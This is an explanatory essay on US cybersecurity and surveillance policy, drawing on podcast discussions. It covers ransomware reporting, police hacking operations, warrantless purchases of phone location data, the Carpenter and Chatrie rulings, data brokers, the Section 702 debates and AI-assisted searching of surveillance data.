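Carlin was more hopeful about a rule CISA had just proposed, which would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks and ransom payments to the government. Officials had no reliable count of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money, so they could not tell whether their countermeasures worked. He wanted the reports to be simple enough for a company to file in the middle of an attack, and he did not want regulators to use them to punish victims.

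Neither kind of report secures a system in advance. A court challenge ended the federal effort to check the cybersecurity of drinking water systems, and Iranian hackers were later found inside many of them. CISA could only ask the operators to change their default passwords. Under Dempsey's floor, the device makers would have had a financial reason not to ship devices with default passwords.

### LockBit and Volt Typhoon

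The Justice Department had meanwhile begun to put prevention ahead of prosecution. Carlin, who helped set up its ransomware task force, compared this to the change in counterterrorism after 11 September 2001, when officials came to see a prosecution after an attack as a sign that they had failed to prevent it. For six months, investigators secretly gave victims of a ransomware group called Hive the keys to unlock their files. The criminals kept spending money on attacks without understanding why victims had stopped paying.

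LockBit was perhaps the most active ransomware group when American, British and other authorities disrupted it in early 2024. They seized the website where it published stolen data to embarrass victims, and used the site to publish information about LockBit instead. Criminals who rent ransomware or share profits have to trust one another, so Carlin thought the damage to the group's reputation mattered as much as the loss of its equipment. When he spoke to Pell, the authorities had hinted that they would expose LockBit's leader but had not named him. By the May episode they had named, indicted and sanctioned him.

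The Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon has a different aim. It entered American ports, energy systems and water utilities so it could disrupt them in a future crisis, according to congressional testimony published by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. The hackers were hard to notice because they mostly used tools already on the systems. The FBI removed their malware from vulnerable devices in the United States. Carlin did not think such intrusions were new, but he was struck by how openly senior officials discussed this one, and he saw the publicity as a way to impose consequences on China.

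The operation did not end the threat. That November, *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary* (Lostri, Cary and Patja, 2024) discussed why Volt Typhoon would not stop. Publicity can ruin a criminal group that depends on its reputation, but a government preparing for war has less reason to care about it.

### When should the police hack?

Wilde and Landi distinguish two kinds of operation. In "hacking the hackers", police break into or take over the equipment that criminals use. In "hack-to-patch", they remove malware from victims' devices, sometimes without telling the owners first. Police from several countries did both in 2021 against Emotet, a botnet, or network of infected computers controlled by criminals. They took over its servers, then sent the infected computers a file that cut their connection to the gang.

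One argument for these operations is that many criminals work from countries such as Russia that will not arrest them, and formal requests for help from foreign police can take months or years. Armed forces can hack too, but using them against ordinary criminals could encourage other states to do the same. Police operations are also easier to scrutinise than military ones, because a judge must approve a warrant and much of the record eventually becomes public.

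Their effectiveness is harder to establish. Landi told Pell there was no agreed measure of success. Officials expected Emotet to return within three months and counted the operation as a success when it took eleven months. The delay probably spared some victims, but this is the judgement of people who took part. Reported US cyber crime losses still reached a record $12.5 billion in 2023.

A change to American court procedure in 2016 made these operations much easier. Until then, a judge could generally authorise a search only within one district. When the FBI investigated a child abuse website called Playpen, it ran the site for two weeks and sent tracking software to more than 1,300 users, but some defendants successfully argued that the warrant did not cover computers outside the district. Under the revised Rule 41, one warrant can cover many districts if the suspects have hidden their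 location by technical means or if the victims are in at least five districts. Wilde told Pell in the May episode that investigators must meet both conditions, but he and Landi write in their paper that either is enough.

Pell asked whether crimes of this kind called for more oversight than an ordinary warrant provides, and Wilde thought they did. The judge who signs the warrant may be approving an operation with diplomatic consequences. Rule 41 is a procedural rule, not a law in which Congress sets out what the FBI may do, and a defendant could challenge the whole practice on that ground. Police software might also damage an innocent person's computer, and it was unclear whether the government would have to pay. The FBI reduced this risk in a 2021 operation against Chinese hackers by having an outside expert check its method first.

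Pell pressed the international question furthest, noting that lawyers disagree about whether breaching another country's sovereignty itself violates international law or sovereignty is only a principle behind more specific rules. Police often cannot ask a country's permission because they do not know where a hidden computer is until they have hacked into it. Wilde saw growing tolerance among allies for accidental intrusions, but he doubted that Moscow would distinguish an FBI operation from a military one. Landi asked whether Americans would accept another country's police hacking into their computers. Rules agreed among allies would help with accidental intrusions, but not with Russia, where many of the criminals are.

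Wilde also warned that companies might neglect their own defences if they expected the government to rescue them. He and Landi argued that police would have less need to hack if suppliers were under pressure to build safer products, which is also the aim of Dempsey's liability scheme.

### Pell on the Trump administration's plans

Pell discussed several of these subjects as a guest on TechTank, a Brookings podcast, in December 2024. She and her colleague Darrell West talked about protecting critical infrastructure, disrupting attackers and using market forces to improve security. According to the summary in Brookings' *What to expect from the Trump administration on cybersecurity* (2024), the main uncertainty was how much of President Biden's programme his successor would keep, but the summary attributes no specific position to Pell. She returned to TechTank in 2025 to discuss senior officials'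 use of the messaging app Signal, after they accidentally added a journalist to a private group.

The White House released its Cyber Strategy for America in March 2026. Speakers compared it with Biden's strategy at a symposium published as the National Institute for Public Policy's *Cyber Threats and the New Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). The government may also lack the capacity to carry out such plans. A later Lawfare podcast discussed cuts to staff and funding at the leading cybersecurity agencies, and a report that described progress in national cyber defence as "stalling". Those cuts would make Dempsey's scheme harder to run, because CISA would need experts to write and update the list of forbidden features.

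## May the government buy or search data about Americans, and what does AI change?

American agencies can often buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Supreme Court strengthened the protection of phone location records in June 2026, but it has not decided whether an agency can avoid the warrant by buying the records. Congress has not banned these purchases. AI makes the question more pressing because it can search and combine more data than human analysts have time to read.

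### Why government lawyers think agencies can buy data

Pell discussed the two main legal arguments for these purchases with law professor Matthew Tokson in *Matthew Tokson on Government Purchases of Private Data* (Pell, Tokson and Patja, 2023). Tokson's *When the Government Buys Sensitive Personal Data* (2023) gives an example of why agencies want the data. In 2018, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began buying access to phone locations from the broker Venntel. The locations came from ordinary weather, shopping and game apps. Officers noticed phones crossing a closed stretch of the Mexican border in a straight line, and worked out that their owners were using a tunnel that ended in a disused Kentucky Fried Chicken restaurant in Arizona. ICE tipped off the local police, who stopped the restaurant owner's car and found drugs. The police gave an "equipment violation" as the reason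 for the stop and kept the phone tracking out of their records.

Other searches expose innocent people. Missouri police investigating the murder of a snake breeder used a service called Fog Reveal to trace one phone's movements over a month. The phone belonged to the family's babysitter, who had nothing to do with the killing, according to Tokson's fuller article, *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024).

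Government lawyers argue that police do not need a warrant to buy what anyone else can buy. In 1985, the Supreme Court ruled that a detective who bought magazines in an adult bookshop had not carried out a search. The lawyers also argue that phone users can't expect data to stay private after giving apps permission to collect it. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the Fourth Amendment, also concluded in 2021 that it did not apply to these purchases, at least under the conditions of the time.

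Tokson replies that the public can't buy what the police are buying. Companies like Venntel sell individual tracking only to government agencies, for thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and some forbid their customers to mention the service in court. Advertisers can buy location data, but usually in large blocks without names. Even if the data were widely available, police might still need a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they needed one to point a heat camera at a house because the public did not routinely use such cameras, even though anyone could buy or rent one.

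Tokson also doubts that users have agreed to police tracking. The Weather Channel's app asked for their location so it could provide local forecasts, and the request did not mention selling the data. More broadly, he argues that courts don't usually let the government work around a constitutional limit. Several agencies began buying location data in the summer of 2018, almost immediately after the Supreme Court restricted their power to demand it.

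One early ruling supports him. A federal trial court allowed a claim to proceed against a Missouri sheriff who had used a commercial phone-tracking service sold only to law enforcement. The ruling is a modest precedent because the court was assuming at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations were true. Few such cases may reach a judge if police hide where their leads came from, so Tokson suggests that the government should have to tell defendants about every search that contributed to the evidence against them.

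### How *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* affect the argument

The 2018 decision, *Carpenter v. United States*, concerned 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, which police had obtained from phone companies without a warrant. Under an older rule, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank. The Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to these records because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone and its movements reveal a lot about them. But the Court called its decision narrow, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

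The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google first supplied locations without names. Police narrowed the list, and Google then identified three people, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

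*Carpenter* had established that police carry out a search when they obtain days or months of location records from a phone company. The Supreme Court has extended this to a few hours of data from a technology company, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Google's Location History could place a phone within about 20 metres and recorded its position roughly every two minutes. The government argued that users had chosen to switch the service on. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected this argument, partly because Google repeatedly urged people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid.

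*Chatrie* badly weakens the argument that app users give up their privacy by agreeing to share their location. It does much less to answer the argument that agencies may buy the data. The majority described a search as happening when police "demand" the information, and a broker who sells willingly has not received a demand. But the ruling strengthens Tokson's point about workarounds, because the Constitution now clearly protects more of the data that agencies are buying. A court could still accept Kerr's distinction between taking and buying.

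### Who else can buy the data?

The data market includes far more than the few companies that serve the police. Sherman told Pell in *Justin Sherman on the Benefits and Limits of a New Law* (Pell, Sherman and Patja, 2024) that there were thousands of data brokers in the United States, including credit reporting agencies and small websites that sell background checks. Many apps also sell their own users' data. Life360, an app parents use to track their children, had been selling the children's locations. Brokers can be evasive about what they hold. One might deny selling data about people with depression but offer a list of people interested in buying antidepressants.

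Sherman and his colleagues at Duke University tested how easily a stranger could buy data on the American armed forces. They searched hundreds of brokers' websites for military terms, then contacted 12 brokers as customers. They used a .org and a .asia web address, and bought data through both. They paid as little as 12 cents a record for the names of serving personnel and details of their health, finances and religion. Brokers also offered location data, which the team did not buy. Checks on buyers were inconsistent. Some brokers refused to sell to an organisation they could not verify, but one said it would skip the identity check if the team paid by wire transfer.

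Pell and colleagues discussed the study mainly as a warning about national security. A foreign spy service could use such records to find an officer with debts and offer money for secrets. Tokson's case against police purchases is persuasive for tracking services that only the police can use, but the Duke team showed that outsiders can buy some sensitive records about named people. For those records, the claim that anyone could have bought them is closer to the truth.

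### Limits on sales to foreign adversaries

In June 2023, Pell and Sherman discussed scams that use data brokers' information and whether Congress would ever regulate the industry. Ten months later, Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act. While the House was debating whether to force the sale of the Chinese-owned app TikTok, some members asked why a foreign government should remain free to buy the same information the app collects from a broker. The House approved the bill by 414 votes to 0, and President Biden signed it on 24 April 2024 as part of a foreign aid package.

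The Act bars brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Sherman liked its broad definition of sensitive data, which includes guesses about a person's health as well as medical records. His main criticism was that the Act covers only brokers with no direct relationship to the people whose data they sell. TikTok deals directly with its users, so it could still legally sell their data to a foreign government. A buyer in a third country could also resell data to China.

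The Act gave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, whose privacy division had only 40 to 45 lawyers. Sherman admired their work but said almost nobody at the agency had the security clearance needed to investigate, for example, a Chinese front company. When Pell asked what two changes he would make with a "magic wand," he said he would regulate the sale of data, whoever sells it, and give the agency more money.

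An executive order from February 2024 came closer to his first wish. It covered large transfers of sensitive data by any company, including an app that sells its own users' locations, and put the Justice Department in charge. Sherman favoured the order, though he disclosed that he had helped the department with it as a consultant. In the episode of 8 April 2024, John Carlin said the order was meant to fill a gap left by the government's powers over foreign investment. The government could use those powers to stop a Chinese company from owning the dating app Grindr, but not to stop Grindr from selling its users' data to the same company.

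Dempsey doubted that the order had a sound legal basis. Biden had issued it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency but exempts the import and export of information. Courts had relied on that exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. "I do think that data is information," Dempsey told Pell and colleagues. He thought the Biden administration was trying to avoid the problem by limiting the order to specific categories, such as genetic, health and location data.

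The Act took effect in June 2024. The Justice Department turned the order into a detailed rule, and the Trump administration let its main provisions take effect in April 2025, with auditing requirements following that October. A company facing a penalty under the rule could still raise Dempsey's objection in court. Neither measure limits what American agencies may buy.

### The House votes on Section 702

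Congress considered limiting those purchases during the debate over Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. Pell hosted a discussion of two rival House bills in *Preston Marquis, Molly Reynolds, and Benjamin Wittes on the Two House FISA* bills (Pell, Marquis and colleagues, 2023). In April 2024 she joined colleagues as a guest on *FISA 702 Passes the House* (Wittes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024), recorded minutes after the vote.

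The main dispute was over searches for Americans in messages the government had already collected. Benjamin Wittes imagined two foreign leaders, both legitimate targets, writing to his colleague Molly Reynolds to ask how Congress works. The FBI could later search the database for her name without a warrant if it had reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence. The FBI had made nearly 280,000 searches that broke the rules. The bill required approval from a supervisor or lawyer before each search and ended searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

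An amendment to require a warrant failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Under the amendment, Pell explained, the FBI would have needed good evidence that Reynolds was an agent of a foreign power, or that the search would turn up evidence of a crime. Section 702 exists to gather foreign intelligence, so Pell expected most cases to depend on whether the person was a foreign agent, which she called "a very high standard". By contrast, she said, a Senate compromise would have let the FBI search first and get a warrant only if it wanted to read the messages it found.

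The government argued that warrants apply to collecting information, and that officials can use whatever they have lawfully collected. Pell added "in fairness" that privacy advocates responded that the government had never obtained a warrant for the Americans' messages, even though it would normally have needed one. She agreed with Wittes that the vote was a win for the government, but she did not say how she would have voted.

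Five other amendments passed, and several expanded the law. One extended the duty to help with surveillance to businesses with access to the equipment that carries or stores messages. The House exempted hotels, coffee shops and libraries, but Pell still called the change "arguably quite an expansion". The bill passed by 273 votes to 147.

Reformers had also wanted to add the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. Pell explained that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts what phone companies and large platforms may give the government, but an agency can buy the data once it reaches a broker. She thought the change in technology made it necessary to reconsider whether existing protections were sufficient. The House passed the reformers' proposal separately the next week, by 219 votes to 199,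 but it never became law.

### Section 702 since the episode

The Senate passed the Section 702 bill just after the midnight deadline on 19 April 2024, renewing the law for only two years, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*. Congress later extended the new deadline by a few weeks, then let the law lapse on 12 June 2026. Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies.

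Surveillance did not stop, because existing court orders remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The orders run until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, unless Congress passes a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each foreign target and will have to show that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

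That would be a substantial loss for the intelligence agencies. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). The figure is a good argument for keeping the programme, but it offers little evidence about whether the FBI needs to search that information for Americans without a warrant.

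In November 2026, supporters hoped to renew the law before the newly elected Democratic majorities took their seats in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes one plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed a quick renewal without major reforms, and many of them wanted a warrant requirement.

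### What AI adds

For a long time, the labour of going through records limited what agencies could do with them. In the Missouri murder case, the police worked closely with a Fog Reveal employee to reconstruct one phone's movements. AI can take over some of this work. One company that runs automated licence plate cameras lets police search its images with phrases such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back", so officers no longer need a plate number or someone to look through the pictures.

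This can be valuable when police have a witness's description of a kidnapper's van and little time. The law mostly allows it, because federal courts have generally ruled that drivers have no right to privacy in a number plate that everyone can see. Some judges have begun to worry about agencies connecting many such records. One asked whether linking the images to a larger network, or enhancing them with AI, could eventually make using the cameras an unconstitutional search. An appeals court raised a similar concern about combining long-term video with facial recognition and automated tracking.

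A federal appeals court ruled that Baltimore police could not record much of the city from aircraft for 12 hours a day without a warrant, although anyone in the street is visible from above. This precedent for treating a large enough collection differently could also apply to an AI system that combines purchased phone locations, number plates and intercepted messages, even if the agency obtained each of them lawfully. The court's reasoning also challenges the government's view that collection is the step that matters under Section 702 and that later searches are routine.

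Agencies are already linking their data. *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026) describes how ICE combines information from private companies with records from other government agencies. *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that witnesses at a July hearing described a growing network of connected databases at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. Critics of the agency organised the hearing, so it was not neutral. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic had a dispute with the federal government, reportedly in part because the company wanted to limit the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

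Chatbots have created another store of personal data. An unidentified suspect in a child exploitation case told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In 2025, federal investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify whoever had typed the question. As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal ruling on whether people have a right to privacy in their chatbot conversations. *Chatrie* has since strengthened the argument that they do, because the Court compared location records to emails and documents that people regard as their own even when a company stores them.

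### Pell on ICE's surveillance tools

Pell made her own argument about surveillance in *ICE acquisition of surveillance technologies accelerates the loss of public trust*, published by Brookings on 20 May 2026. In January, Homeland Security agents had shot and killed two American citizens during an immigration operation in Minneapolis. Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine then questioned whether new funding was paying for "unsupervised" surveillance by ICE. Pell shared their concern but partly blamed Congress for failing to regulate the technology.

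Her main example is the cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone tower to identify and locate nearby phones. Federal investigators have used these simulators since at least the mid-1990s, and ICE has had them since at least 2008. In 2015, the Justice Department told its investigators to get a warrant before using one in most criminal cases, and Homeland Security adopted the same policy. But no statute requires this, so either department can change its policy. A House committee recommended legislation in 2016, and ten years later Congress had not passed any. Pell also points out that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which she worked to reform as a committee lawyer, dates from before smartphones.

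She writes that ICE may have used the simulators at protests, which would be a serious concern "if true". Her argument barely involves AI. She includes facial recognition in a list of ICE's tools taken from the Washington Post, but makes no claim about how ICE uses it or about AI in general.

The history she tells is good evidence that Congress neglected the problem. It is less clear that a statute would have restrained ICE, especially since she also quotes the senators complaining that Homeland Security disregards existing law. Still, a statute would at least give judges a rule to enforce, which an internal policy does not. *Chatrie*, decided nearly six weeks after her article, helps her case for a warrant, but it concerned stored records that police obtained from a company. The Court did not decide whether agents need a warrant to locate a phone in real time with their own equipment.
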